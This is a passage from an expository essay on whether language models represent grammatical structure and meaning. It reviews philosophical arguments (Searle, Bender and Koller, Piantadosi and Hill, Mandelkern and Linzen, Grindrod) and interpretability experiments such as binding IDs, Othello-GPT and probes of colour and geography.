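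A circuit that carries grammatical number from the subject to the verb embodies the agreement rule, but none of these studies found a state that expresses the rule itself. Still, as with the calculator's gears and wheels, a model could embody the rule while its number feature represents whether a particular subject is singular or plural.

It is harder to establish whether the feature represents this. Solinsky and Pakhomov make a weaker claim. On their "purely behaviorist" account of meaning, a feature means "plural noun" because plural nouns cause it and it causes plural verbs. On that account, a plural feature that appears in the wrong place has unusual causes or effects, but it isn't false. A metalinguistic representation would have to be correct or incorrect about the sentence's subject.

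Schiffman's direction is weak evidence that the model represents the subject's number. The method selects the direction for its effect on verbs, so it could equally mean "use a plural verb". The model's state at the noun is a better candidate for representing the subject's number. Lasri and colleagues found that BERT encodes number differently for nouns and verbs, and that erasing the verb directions at the subject did not hurt the model's performance.

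Sentences like "The keys to the cabinet fell", whose verb doesn't show number, would allow a more decisive experiment. Researchers could change the model's state at "keys" to represent a singular subject, then test whether the model continued with "it" instead of "they" and whether it answered "singular" when asked about the subject's number. If the change affected only the choice between "is" and "are" in other sentences, researchers would have little reason to describe the state as more than a step in choosing a verb form.

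The state might instead represent that there are several keys. Words like "scissors" could separate the two possibilities, because "scissors" takes a plural verb even when there is only one pair. If the state is high for a single pair of scissors, it follows the grammar of the word rather than the number of objects.

Even if the number feature is a metalinguistic representation, it is far less than a parse tree, since it has only two values and doesn't indicate which noun is the subject. The model has to select the right noun by some other means, and it would need the structure of the sentence to do that. Solinsky and Pakhomov looked for a "subject" feature in the queries and keys that direct attention, but their method failed there. Removing an extracted feature weakened an important link between subject and verb by more than half in 11.0% of cases, compared with 11.6% for random directions.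 Boguraev and colleagues' direction is similarly limited, since it only distinguishes sentences with a gap from those without one. A model could have both the number feature and this direction without having any state that groups "on the table" into a phrase.

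## Whether tracking form can amount to representing meaning

If a model reads "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" when the keys are in someone's pocket, a state that represents the keys as being on the table is wrong. A state that represents "keys" as the plural subject is still correct, because it is about the sentence. A model can also track syntax when there is almost nothing about the world to represent, as when it chooses the right verb in a nonsense sentence.

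A system could also represent what a sentence says without representing its syntax. Devitt suggests that people understand speech this way, and a language model might do the same. "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat was chased by the dog" have different grammatical subjects but describe the same chase. A state that represents the subject should therefore differ between the two sentences, while a state that represents the chase should not.

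Evidence that a model represents syntax is therefore not evidence that it represents what sentences mean. Some philosophers and computer scientists argue that a system trained only on text cannot represent meaning at all. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey on a related question, in which about half of the natural language processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

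### Searle's room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle imagines a person who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook written in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The person looks up the shapes of the characters, follows the rules and passes back other characters, which the people outside take to be a native speaker's answers. The person still doesn't understand any Chinese. Searle thinks that a computer running a program is in the same position. His argument is roughly this:

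1. A program manipulates symbols only according to their shapes, which Searle calls their syntax.
2. Manipulating symbols according to their shapes is not enough to give them meaning.
3. So running a program is not enough to give its symbols meaning.

Searle uses "syntax" to mean the formal properties of symbols in general, not grammar in particular. A state that represents "keys" as the subject of a sentence already has meaning in his sense, because it is about a word. So if his argument shows that a language model can't represent the world, it also shows that the model can't represent grammar, and it can't support the view that models represent grammar but not the world.

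The premise that shapes are not enough for meaning is the weakest. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, calls it an empirical claim, so it may be false. Searle's story supports it with an intuition about whether the person in the room understands, but a state can have content without understanding anything. For example, neurons in the visual cortex probably represent edges without understanding what an edge is.

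Even if the premise is true, it means only that a program is not enough *by itself*. A trained language model also has a history. People wrote its training text to talk about the world, and developers adjusted the model in response to its answers. Most people who think language models can have meaning appeal to this history.

### The octopus

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made an argument specifically about language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They imagine two English speakers stranded on neighbouring islands who send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen most of the things the messages describe, but it learns which signals tend to follow which. Then it cuts the cable and starts sending its own replies.

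Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail when a castaway asked something like how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, note that language models often answer such questions plausibly. They therefore retell the story so that the castaways might never notice the change. Bender and Koller's main argument doesn't depend on the octopus failing:

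1. The meaning of an expression is a relation between the expression and something outside language, such as what a speaker intends to communicate.
2. The training text contains only expressions.
3. Nobody can learn a relation from data that contain only one side of it.
4. So a model trained only on text cannot learn meaning.

The premise about learning is doubtful. In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) replies that statistical analysis often uncovers latent variables, which help explain the data but aren't recorded in it. In some older models that give each word one vector, the step from "man" to "woman" is roughly the same as the step from "king" to "queen", although the training text doesn't label any word as masculine or feminine. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that the form of language often reflects what it describes. People tend to report events in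 the order they happened, as in "I came, I saw, I conquered", and to mention what is nearer first, as in "here and there".

Bender and Koller could reply that grammatical subjects are words in the text, but keys are not. A model might learn every pattern in how people write about keys and still have no connection to keys. The psychologist Stevan Harnad made a similar point in 1990 about learning Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only in Chinese. The learner would go from one unknown symbol to another. This raises the questions of whether patterns in text can give a model's states the right connection to things, and whether meaning requires such a connection.

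### Titus's statistical explanation

Titus (2024), in *Does ChatGPT have semantic understanding?*, argues from what best explains the models' behaviour:

1. A system understands language only if the meanings of its states help to explain, causally, what it does.
2. In human writing, what words mean correlates strongly with where they occur, so a system that is sensitive only to where words occur can produce text that looks meaningful.
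3. If this sensitivity is enough to explain a model's behaviour, we should prefer that explanation because it is simpler.
4. So we should not conclude that language models understand language.

Titus calls the first premise the Functioning Criterion and the simpler explanation the Statistical Hypothesis. Word2Vec, for example, learns its word vectors by predicting nearby words. Researchers tested these vectors on analogies such as "brother is to sister as grandson is to what?" One version solved 55% of the analogies about meaning and 59% of those about grammar, while another solved 24% and 64%. Titus accepts that such vectors *carry* information about meaning, but denies that this shows the system *functions* to carry it.

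Another example comes from a well-known psychology experiment in which people read that Linda studied philosophy and cared deeply about social justice. They tend to judge that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Bhatia (2017) found that three kinds of word vectors also place Linda's description closer to "feminist bank teller" than to "bank teller". Titus replies that descriptions like Linda's often occur near the word "feminist", so the result doesn't require any representation of what a feminist is.

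The premise about simplicity is the questionable one, because it treats the two explanations as rivals. A model learns agreement from statistics about words, but interventions show that it chooses verbs partly by using a state that tracks whether the subject is plural. An explanation that mentioned only statistics would leave out this state. Similarly, a model might predict words by tracking what a text is about. Millière and Buckner call it the "redescription fallacy" to conclude from a model's initial training, which rewards only token prediction, that the model does nothing else.

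Titus thinks the most interesting objection is that models may become sensitive to meaning in order to predict text, but that a causal study of BERT did not provide strong evidence for this. Titus's argument therefore depends on the available evidence, and better experiments could overturn it. The argument is most convincing for Word2Vec, which in effect compresses a table of how strongly words are associated with their neighbours. A transformer computes new vectors for every sentence, so it is harder to show that associations between words explain everything it does.

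### Meaningful words and meaningful states

A photocopier can produce a page with the sentence "The keys are on the table." The copied words are meaningful because a person wrote the original, even though nothing in the photocopier represents keys. If an ant happens to trace the words "Nero played while Rome burned" in the sand, they only look like a sentence.

Language models are harder to classify than either, because they write sentences that no person has written before. But the photocopier example shows that we need to establish separately that the word "keys" in a model's output refers to keys and that some state inside the model is about keys. Only the second would mean that the model represents what its sentences mean. Some replies to the sceptics establish at most that the model's words refer to things.

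### Meaning as inferential role

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the assumption that meaning depends on reference, the connection between a word and a thing. The phrase "perpetual motion machine" has meaning even though no such machine exists. They argue that a concept's meaning comes from how it relates to other concepts. People who have the concept of a key expect keys to open locks, and if they hear that the keys are on the table, they can infer that the table is under the keys. Text contains much evidence about such relations.

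Piantadosi and Hill define a concept's role by how a system's internal states relate to one another. They conclude that nobody can tell whether a model has meanings from its design, training text or training goal alone. The proposal also requires more than syntax, because "keys" and "clouds" are both plural nouns and can occupy the same place in a syntax tree, but only keys open locks.

The main objection is that relations among concepts don't determine what the concepts are about. Suppose someone swapped the words "left" and "right" in every text ever written. "The cup is left of the plate" would still imply that the plate is right of the cup. "Most people write with their right hand" would become "Most people write with their left hand," but the pattern of relations would be the same, with two labels exchanged. If a model learned only this pattern, nothing it learned would determine which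 side either word stands for.

Coelho Mollo and Millière think that inferential role may be enough for words like "and", whose meaning may consist entirely of the inferences they allow. For most other words, they argue, inferential role only connects one representation to another. Millière and Buckner add that if a concept's meaning depends on the whole network of concepts, learning that some keys are plastic cards threatens to change the meaning of every other concept too. They also note that the philosopher Ned Block's version of the theory included links to perception and action, which a text-only model lacks in any straightforward sense.

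The relations between words might still help to explain reference without replacing it. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) argues that if language models refer at all, they do so because people's use of words to refer to things leaves traces in these relations. Training can then turn the traces into stable numerical relations inside a model.

### Words that inherit their reference

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, suggest that a model can get reference from its training text. They draw on externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. For example, many people's only belief about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano is that he discovered certain axioms of arithmetic, which Richard Dedekind actually discovered first. When they say "Peano", they still refer to Peano, not Dedekind. According to the philosopher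 Saul Kripke, this is because they got the name from other speakers, in a chain that goes back to people who named him.

Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model's words may refer to things because of how people used those words in its training text. The people who wrote "Peano" were referring to Peano, so the word may still refer to him when a model produces it. Most people who use his name never met him, and the model doesn't need to have met him either.

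One difficulty is that, in Kripke's chains, speakers pass on a name's reference only if they intend to use the name for the same thing as the people they learned it from. Someone who names a dog "Castro" doesn't intend this, so their new use of the name refers to the dog and not to the Cuban leader. It is unclear whether a language model can intend anything. Millière and Buckner describe two replies. Koch (2025) argues that a model's design can replace the intention, because it ensures that the model continues past usage. Pepp (2025) argues that the intention isn't required, because even mechanical repetition can pass on reference.

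Neither reply easily covers names that a model invents. If a model draws a picture out of keyboard characters and names part of it, the name has no earlier use to inherit its reference from. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) call this the "novel reference problem" and suggest that we might credit models with intentions if doing so best explains what they do.

Søgaard objects that inherited reference is too easy to get, because a model that has learned only that capital letters often follow full stops is just as connected to its training text as a much better model. Mandelkern and Linzen could accept this, since they claim only that a model's words can refer. But then their argument leaves open whether the model represents anything.

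### Grindrod's two theories of language

Grindrod also defends the view that models' outputs are meaningful. Grindrod thinks philosophers should turn to theories of linguistic meaning because people want to know whether models use words as ordinary speakers do. Philosophers often ask instead whether models meet the conditions for mental content.

In one of these theories, Gareth Evans described a naming practice as a body of information that a community associates with a name. Producers deal directly with the named person or thing and add information to the practice, while consumers only use the information that others provide. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle". Grindrod argues that language models are consumers of every name they use, so they depend on people to connect words to the world but can still use the words meaningfully.

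The other theory is Ruth Millikan's. Speakers and hearers both benefit when a word reliably produces a certain response, so people keep using the word, and producing that response is its function. A use of a word is meaningful if this function helps to explain why the word appears there. The ant's marks don't meet this condition. Grindrod thinks that a language model's words do, because training makes the model sensitive to the reasons people use words where they do. A program that only picked the word that most often follows the previous one would not be sensitive enough.

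Intentions are a problem here too. If a speaker's "bank" means a riverbank and not a financial institution, the obvious explanation is that the speaker intended it to. Evans himself thought speakers must intend to take part in a particular naming practice, but Grindrod drops this condition. Grindrod suggests that the later conversation could settle what an ambiguous word means. Words like "that" are harder to explain, because people often point to show what they mean, and a chatbot can't. Grindrod accepts that this needs more work, and proposes that intentions may be one route to meaning but that language models take another.

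Grindrod doesn't claim that this gives models states about the world, and argues that initial training on text is unlikely to give them any mental content. But applying Evans's theory does depend on what is inside a model, because consumers have to store information associated with a name. Grindrod thinks models clearly do this, since they can answer questions about what they name and rephrase or expand their answers.

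### Training models to be accurate

In 2021, the philosopher Patrick Butlin questioned whether predicting the next word could ever give a model's states content about the world. On theories that explain content by function, a state's content depends on what counts as success. In next-word prediction, success means matching the text. If a story continues "The keys are on the table", a state that leads the model to predict "table" has succeeded even if the keys never existed.

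Grindrod supports this worry by imagining a model trained on an elaborate artificial language in which no word stands for anything. The model could still predict the language well, and could presumably learn to track nouns and subjects, but its sentences would not be about anything. This shows that good prediction doesn't require states about the world. Training on ordinary text could still produce such states, because ordinary text, unlike the artificial text, depends on facts about the world. Grindrod reports that Butlin has since modified his view.

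Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that a language model's immediate function is to match text, but argue that some of its states can acquire further functions. They distinguish several senses of "grounding" and argue that only referential grounding, the connection between a representation and what it represents, solves the grounding problem. They think a state is referentially grounded only if it carries information about something in the world and was selected for carrying it.

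One argument is that language models indirectly meet the requirement that a representation carry information about what it represents. Most people have never been near enriched uranium but can think about it because of what others have said and written, and a model's states can carry information about uranium in a similar way.

They attribute selection mainly to the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. Suppose developers ask a model for the capital of Australia and get two fluent, grammatical answers, one naming Canberra and the other Sydney. Judges choose the more accurate answer, and training makes the model more likely to give answers like it. Over many such questions, training preserves and strengthens the states that help the model answer accurately. The success of these states now depends on facts about Australia as well as on patterns in text.

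Grindrod finds it odd that such a minor stage of training could make the difference between having content and lacking it, since models were already impressive without that stage. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that being impressive and having content are separate matters. This is a good reply, because a frog's brain state may represent a fly although the frog can't write an essay, and a system could write a good essay without having any states that represent the world.

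It is harder to say exactly what this training selects for, because judges can only reward answers they believe are accurate. If most of them thought Sydney was the capital, training would favour "Sydney", so a state's function might be to track what people believe about Australia. Coelho Mollo and Millière could answer that the judges' beliefs are usually true, so training mostly favours states that track the facts. This reply works best for facts that judges know or can easily check.

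The argument also applies less directly to a sentence in a story, such as "The keys to the cabinet are on the table." There may be no real keys, so judges can check a model's answers about them only against the text. Training could still favour states that track what the story says, but that is different from tracking a fact about the world, such as the capital of Australia.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that next-word prediction alone can sometimes be enough for a model to represent meaning. Each situation can be described in many ways, so a model may predict text more efficiently by keeping track of the situation than by memorising descriptions. Their main example is a model trained on moves in the board game Othello. They expect such cases to be limited to certain domains.

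*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what referential grounding achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding, and whether models could succeed just as well without it. In a later blog post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière repeat that having states with content doesn't entail understanding language or having a mind. They add that a good theory of content for neural networks should help predict what happens when researchers change those states. They also suggest that models might represent the world in ways that don't match human concepts, because their training is so different from human learning. For example, a state that helps a model talk about keys might represent something English has no word for.

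### Søgaard's five positions

Søgaard classifies positions in the debate by asking whether models have inferential meaning, whether they have reference, and where any reference comes from. Inferential meaning concerns relations between pieces of text, such as the inference from "She bought a car" to "She bought a vehicle". Søgaard considers 16 combinations of answers logically possible, and researchers have defended five of them. One of these positions, which Søgaard attributes to the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick and others, relies on the structure of a model's internal representations.

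| Position | Defenders, according to Søgaard | Inferential meaning? | Reference? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Form only | Searle; Bender and Koller | No | No |
| Inference only | Piantadosi and Hill | Yes | No |
| Internal structure | Pavlick; Søgaard's earlier work | Yes | Yes, because relations inside the model match relations in the world |
| Inherited reference | Mandelkern and Linzen | Yes | Yes, because the model's words belong to a history of use |
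| Chatbots only | Butlin; Coelho Mollo and Millière | Yes | Yes, but only after training on human feedback |

Søgaard suspects that the first two groups mostly agree and use the word "syntax" differently. Søgaard also argues that the only way to deny that models have inferential meaning is to say that they have memorised all their inferences, and that they don't have enough memory for this. But Titus can deny it another way, by accepting that models draw new inferences and saying that general statistics about words explain them without meanings. This disagreement is about what causes the inferences, not just about how to use a word.

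Piantadosi and Hill disagree with Pavlick about whether the relations inside a model are enough for reference or only for inference. Søgaard sides with Pavlick in favor of reference, mainly because researchers have found close matches between language models' vectors and other kinds of representations, such as those of images. He calls this "weak" reference because it connects a model to other representations of the world rather than directly to the world.

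Søgaard objects to the view that only chatbots refer by imagining a model whose answers are already so good that training on human feedback doesn't change it. The models before and after this training would be identical, but on this view only the second would refer to anything. Søgaard finds it absurd that, if people shared copies of both online, some copies would refer and others would not.

Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that identical models can differ in content if they have different histories. History matters for banknotes too, since a perfect copy isn't money if a forger printed it. They also allow that next-word prediction may sometimes be enough, so they don't fully belong to the "chatbots only" group.

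Søgaard's own view combines internal structure with inherited reference. A model might get the meanings of colour words mainly from the structure of its representations, and the reference of proper names mainly from the history of their use. But Søgaard counts a system as having semantics if either its outputs or its internal states have meaning, and a history of use could give meaning to the outputs alone. It could make the word "Peano" in a model's output refer to Peano even if no activation was about him.

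## Evidence on whether models represent what sentences say

A model state that represents the chase in "The dog chased the cat" has to change when the two animals swap roles, even though the words stay the same. An experiment that compares only sentences on different topics can't test for such a state, because the words alone, regardless of order, would be enough to tell the sentences apart.

### Comparing models with brains

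Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki wrote 108 sentences for *When word order matters* (2025), in six groups of sentences that share most of their words. (James Fodor, the first author, is not the philosopher Jerry Fodor.) One group begins with "The cameraman brought the equipment to the director". Some versions add details, such as a time or place, and others swap the roles, as in "The director brought the cameraman to the equipment". Thirty people read all the sentences in a brain scanner.

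Brain scans and model activations are different kinds of measurement, so Fodor and colleagues compared their patterns of similarity. For every pair of sentences, they calculated how similar the two patterns of brain activity were and how similar the model's two vectors were. They then ranked the pairs by each measure and correlated the rankings. A positive correlation means that pairs with more similar vectors tend to produce more similar brain activity, while a negative correlation means that they tend to produce less similar brain activity.

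They tested an average of word vectors, which ignores word order, and five transformers. They also tested two systems that explicitly encode the relations between words. One represents each sentence as a graph of an event and its participants. The other sorts the words by role, such as the one who acts and the thing acted on, and computes a separate vector for each role. Across all 5,778 pairs of sentences, every approach correlated positively with activity in the brain's language areas. The 918 pairs from within the same group were harder. The table shows the correlations for these pairs, including those with similarity ratings from a separate group of about 500 people.

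| Approach | Match with brain activity | Match with people's ratings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average of word vectors | −0.20 | 0.44 |
| Transformers | −0.05 | 0.64 |
| Graph of relations | 0.05 | 0.53 |
| One vector per role | 0.07 | 0.70 |

The average of word vectors does badly because it is nearly identical for a sentence and its swapped version, while readers' brains respond to the two differently. The transformers' representations of the two are also too similar, but to a lesser degree.

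But even the best match with the brain is very weak, and people's ratings had almost no correlation with the brain activity for these pairs. A poor match therefore doesn't show that a system fails to represent who did what to whom, since the same reasoning would apply to the human raters. Fodor and colleagues suggest that the two tasks were too different, because the raters compared sentences side by side while the people in the scanner read them one at a time.

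The study also contains good evidence that a language model can work out who did what to whom. When Fodor and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rate the similarity of the sentences directly, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with people's ratings, higher than any other method. The system with one vector per role, which matched the brain most closely, also relied on GPT-4 to identify the roles.

This kind of comparison concerns the structure of the vehicles, because it measures whether two sets of states are arranged similarly. A system that stored each sentence's meaning under an arbitrary code number would have a correlation of about zero, even if it represented every meaning correctly. A good match can also have an irrelevant cause. One reviewer of *When word order matters* pointed out that the systems with explicit structure matched activity in the visual cortex best, which suggests that how the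 sentences looked might explain part of the result. Controlling for activity in the visual areas, which was done in reply, reduced the transformers' correlations much more than those of the role-based system. *When word order matters* also emphasises that its results show only that transformers' vectors for whole sentences are not arranged as the brain's patterns are, not that transformers fail to represent roles.

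### From structure to interpretation

"He" can refer to the boy in "When he finished his essay, the boy was happy", but not in "He was happy when the boy finished his essay". The pronoun comes before "the boy" in both sentences, so word order doesn't explain the difference.

Linguists explain it with a rule about syntax trees called Principle C. A pronoun c-commands everything else inside the smallest branching phrase that contains it, and a description such as "the boy" can't take its reference from a pronoun that c-commands it. In the first sentence, the smallest branching phrase around "he" lies within the "when" clause, which doesn't include "the boy". In the second, it is the whole sentence. The same rule explains why "Who said he finished his essay?" can be about someone who described their own essay, while "Who did he say finished his essay?" can't.

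Coopmans and Martin, in *Diverging views on the role of structured representations in linguistics and language modeling*, argue that language models will have trouble learning such rules. These sentences are all good English and differ only in what they can mean. Text contains the sentences people write but not the interpretations they reject, so a model might predict words well without learning Principle C. In November 2024, Coopmans and Martin asked GPT-4o about "He was happy when the boy finished his essay". It correctly answered that "he" was someone other than the boy, but when they asked whether "he" could be the boy, it said this was possible if the context made it clear. Children reject that interpretation by about age three.

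Text reveals more about interpretation than the argument implies. A story that contains "He was happy when the boy finished his essay" will probably mention both people again, perhaps a teacher and a pupil. A model that treated them as one person would predict the rest of the story less well, so training somewhat favors distinguishing them.

The conversation with GPT-4o is also weak evidence. GPT-4o's first answer was right, and the follow-up question tested its ability to do linguistics as much as its understanding of the sentence. Principle C also has apparent exceptions. In "Nobody trusts Oscar any more. Even he doesn't trust Oscar", "he" naturally refers to Oscar, so GPT-4o was not obviously wrong to say that context can matter. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4o, so its answers are of little use for judging current ones. A better test would use many sentences and check which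 person a model goes on to write about.

Such tests concern only what structure the model represents, in this case which person was happy and which one finished the essay. A model could pass them no matter how its activations are arranged.

### Form and meaning inside the models

*Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (He, Nie and colleagues, 2025) compares how well six models with seven or eight billion weights handle form and meaning. It uses pairs of sentences with one small difference. One pair that tests form is "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim", and one that tests meaning is "A whisk adds air to a mixture" and "A cup adds air to a mixture".

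One study tested language models in three ways: by comparing the probabilities they gave to two sentences, by asking them a question about the sentences, and by training a probe to tell good sentences from bad ones. To check that the probe wasn't just memorising sentences, the researchers also trained it on random vectors and lowered its scores where it did well on those. On syntax, the models scored 97% with the probe but only 56% when asked a question. All three methods gave better results for form than for meaning, and the probes usually did their best on meaning in later layers than on form.

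He and colleagues conclude that the models grasp form better than meaning. But their pairs test knowledge of what things are like rather than understanding of what sentences say. Someone who has never seen a whisk can understand "A whisk adds air to a mixture" without knowing whether it is true. The two sentences in that pair also have the same structure, so the test doesn't show whether a model can use structure to work out who did what to whom.

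They also found that models did better on meaning in languages where they did better on form, and suggest that the models' grasp of meaning may depend on form. The comparison covered only English, Chinese and German. A simpler explanation is that models learn both better in languages with more training text.

Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, tried to separate form from meaning in the activations of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion weights. They used sentences such as "We must carefully observe the rules" and "We can barely see the stars", which have the same sequence of word classes (pronoun, modal verb, adverb, verb, article, plural noun) but unrelated meanings. Averaging the vectors of many such sentences should cancel out their different meanings and leave what their syntax has in common. To isolate meaning, they averaged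 the vectors of a sentence's translations into six languages.

They then removed the direction of each average from the sentence's vector, using the same kind of subtraction that erases grammatical number. The table shows how often a probe could still identify the sequence of word classes, and how often the correct paraphrase was among the three sentences with the most similar vectors. The example's paraphrase was "The rules must be followed with care".

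| What they removed | Word classes identified | Paraphrase found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 85% | 85% |
| The sentence's syntax average | 10% | 90% |
| The sentence's meaning average | 85% | 66% |
| An unrelated syntax average | 81% | 85% |
| An unrelated meaning average | 85% | 83% |

Removing the syntax average almost destroyed the information about word classes and slightly improved paraphrase search. Removing the meaning average did the reverse, to a smaller degree. The two kinds of information are therefore at least partly separate in the model's vectors. Syntax was prominent in nearly every layer, while meaning was strongest in the middle ones.

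Acevedo and colleagues also measured whether paraphrases had similar neighbours among the other sentences. Removing syntax did weaken the similarity of meaning on this measure, but removing meaning barely changed the similarity of syntax. They take this asymmetry as a possible sign that syntax is independent of meaning in language models, as some linguists think it is in people. But the paraphrase search in the table doesn't show the same asymmetry, so the asymmetry may depend on the measure.

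These results show that a sentence's vector has components that researchers can remove separately, but they don't show that either component represents the structure of anything. Sentences with the same sequence of word classes can have different trees. In "I ate the mango with a spoon", the last three words go with "ate", but in "I liked the twist in the plot", the last three go with "the twist". The meaning average might likewise contain little more than a sentence's topic. Translations of "The dog chased the cat" have much in common with translations of "The cat chased the dog", and a paraphrase is easy to find by topic when the other sentences are about stars and foxes. Adding role swaps like those in the brain study would test whether the meaning average captures who did what to whom. Acevedo and colleagues also didn't change the activations while the model was writing, so they haven't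 shown that the model uses either component.

### Binding people to their properties

Suppose a model reads "Maria lives in Lima. Tom lives in Oslo." To answer the question "Where does Tom live?", it has to keep track of which city goes with which person, as well as which people and cities were mentioned.

Millière and Buckner describe a mechanism for this that Feng and Steinhardt found in language models in 2023. The model adds an abstract "binding ID" vector to the activation for a person and a matching one to the activation for that person's city. The vector works like a pair of cloakroom tickets, which show that a coat belongs to a customer without describing either. In a simplified version with three numbers, the third number is the ticket:

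```
Maria    (4, 1, 0) + (0, 0, 1)  =  (4, 1, 1)
Lima     (2, 3, 0) + (0, 0, 1)  =  (2, 3, 1)
Tom      (1, 5, 0) + (0, 0, 2)  =  (1, 5, 2)
Oslo     (3, 0, 0) + (0, 0, 2)  =  (3, 0, 2)
```

To answer "Where does Tom live?", the model finds the city whose third number matches Tom's, which is Oslo. If an experimenter swaps the two cities' third numbers, making Lima (2, 3, 2) and Oslo (3, 0, 1), the model should answer that Tom lives in Lima, even though the text hasn't changed. Feng and Steinhardt made changes of this kind, and the models' answers switched as expected.

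This evidence concerns both the structure of the activations and the structure of what the text says. Each activation has a part that identifies the person or city and a part that links it to something else. The links match who lives where according to the text. The model uses these links, and they could be wrong. If Tom's activation had the linking part from Maria's, the model would place Tom in Lima, which would be a mistake about where Tom lives, not about grammar.

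The tickets might link only the words "Tom" and "Oslo", not a person and a city. Longer texts could help decide which. For example, a story might refer to Tom by name, then as "Maria's brother", and later as "he". If all three expressions have the same ticket, it more plausibly represents a person in the story than a word.

A shared ticket also doesn't specify how two things are related. It would be the same for "Tom lives in Oslo" and "Tom hates Oslo", so the relation has to come from the verb. For "The dog chased the cat", a ticket shared by both animals would show that they were involved in the same chase but not which one was chasing. To represent that, a model needs something more, such as a vector for each role, as in Smolensky's tensor products.

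### A model that tracks a game board

In the board game Othello, players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves gives only the squares the players chose, so anyone reading it has to work out the colour of a disc halfway through a game from the earlier moves.

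Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move from lists of moves in the board game Othello. They gave it neither the rules nor a picture of the board, but it learned to predict legal moves almost without error. Their probes could read from its activations whether each square was empty, black or white, but only probes with a hidden layer did this well. Neel Nanda and colleagues then found that linear probes were enough if the discs were labelled "mine" and "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move. The earlier linear probes had failed because they used the wrong labels.

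Li and colleagues also changed the activations so that a probe read one disc as having the opposite colour. Othello-GPT then predicted moves that would be legal on the altered board. It did so even for boards that can't arise in a real game, so its predictions couldn't have been copied from games in its training data.

The experiment provides evidence about which internal states do the representing and what they represent. Parts of the model's activations correspond to individual squares, and researchers can change these parts one at a time. Together, they correspond to a board position, which the model uses to choose moves. Training also gives them a plausible function, because tracking the board helps the model predict legal moves.

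*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 post by another group of researchers, including Adam Karvonen and Can Rager, reports that Othello-GPT seems to work out the board using many separate rules of thumb, each covering a small part of it. One such rule might be that if a player has just moved to a certain corner and the next square along has an opposing disc, that disc probably changes colour. A programmer would instead write a single procedure that works for any line of discs.

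The finding is evidence against the claim that Othello-GPT embodies the general rule for changing the colour of discs. It also suggests that the model is likely to go wrong in unusual positions that its rules of thumb don't cover. Some people take it to show that the model has no real representation of the board, but how a system arrives at a state is a separate question from what the state represents. A person who works out a position with a hundred rules of thumb can still have a correct idea of where the discs are.

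Othello is an easy case, however, because a model that has the whole list of moves has all the information it needs to work out the board, while a text about keys doesn't determine where any real keys are.

### When a match with the world counts

Researchers have found matches between language models' activations and things outside text, several of which Williams discusses. Abdou and colleagues (2021) found that words for similar colours produce similar activations in BERT and two related models, so the arrangement of the activations partly matches that of the colours. Gurnee and Tegmark found directions in the activations of Llama 2 and Pythia models that correspond to the dates of events and the locations of places.

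These matches could be by-products, because the patterns in how people use words like "turquoise" and "navy" partly mirror the colours, and a model might use only its match with those patterns. Williams therefore applies the same two requirements as for brains: the model's processing has to respond to the relations among its activations, and its success has to depend on those relations matching the colours or places.

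There is some evidence that models meet the first requirement. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) found that when models answer questions about capital cities, they add a particular vector to an activation that would otherwise produce "Poland", and so produce "Warsaw". Adding the same vector in other sentences turned "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu", though in 37% of cases it had no effect. Still, the result suggests that some relations between activations, here the step from a country to its capital, affect what a model writes.

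The second requirement is harder to test because it depends on what counts as success. Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but few people hear about it and most still write that the capital is Warsaw. A model that answers "Warsaw" fails if its task is to state the capital, but succeeds if its task is to predict what people write. Williams thinks a model's training determines which task it has, and that giving true answers becomes part of that task only with later training on human judgements.

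A model that only predicts text could still represent facts about the world as a step towards its predictions. To imitate someone who is bad at geography, for example, it might start from the real capitals and then introduce mistakes. Williams therefore proposes an experiment that separates facts from patterns in text. People may mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra, its capital. Researchers could adjust a model's activations to match either the real capitals or the cities people most often mention with each country, and see which change improves the model's performance more. They would measure how well the model predicts text if it has had only initial training, and how accurately it answers if it was trained on human judgements.

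Chen and colleagues (2023) did part of this experiment. They used probes to find the directions for latitude and longitude in two models, then moved the activation for a city further from its true location. The models became much worse at completing sentences such as "Tokyo is located in the country of". Moving activations closer to the true location helped only a little.

The experiment is evidence about the vehicles because it shows that the models use this part of their arrangement. Williams gives two reasons why it doesn't yet show that the models represent real places. First, the models had only learned to predict text, but Chen and colleagues judged their answers by whether they were true. Second, Chen and colleagues didn't test the rival explanation that the models rely on which place names occur together in text. Tokyo and Osaka, for example, are near each other on the map, but their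 names also appear together in many sentences.
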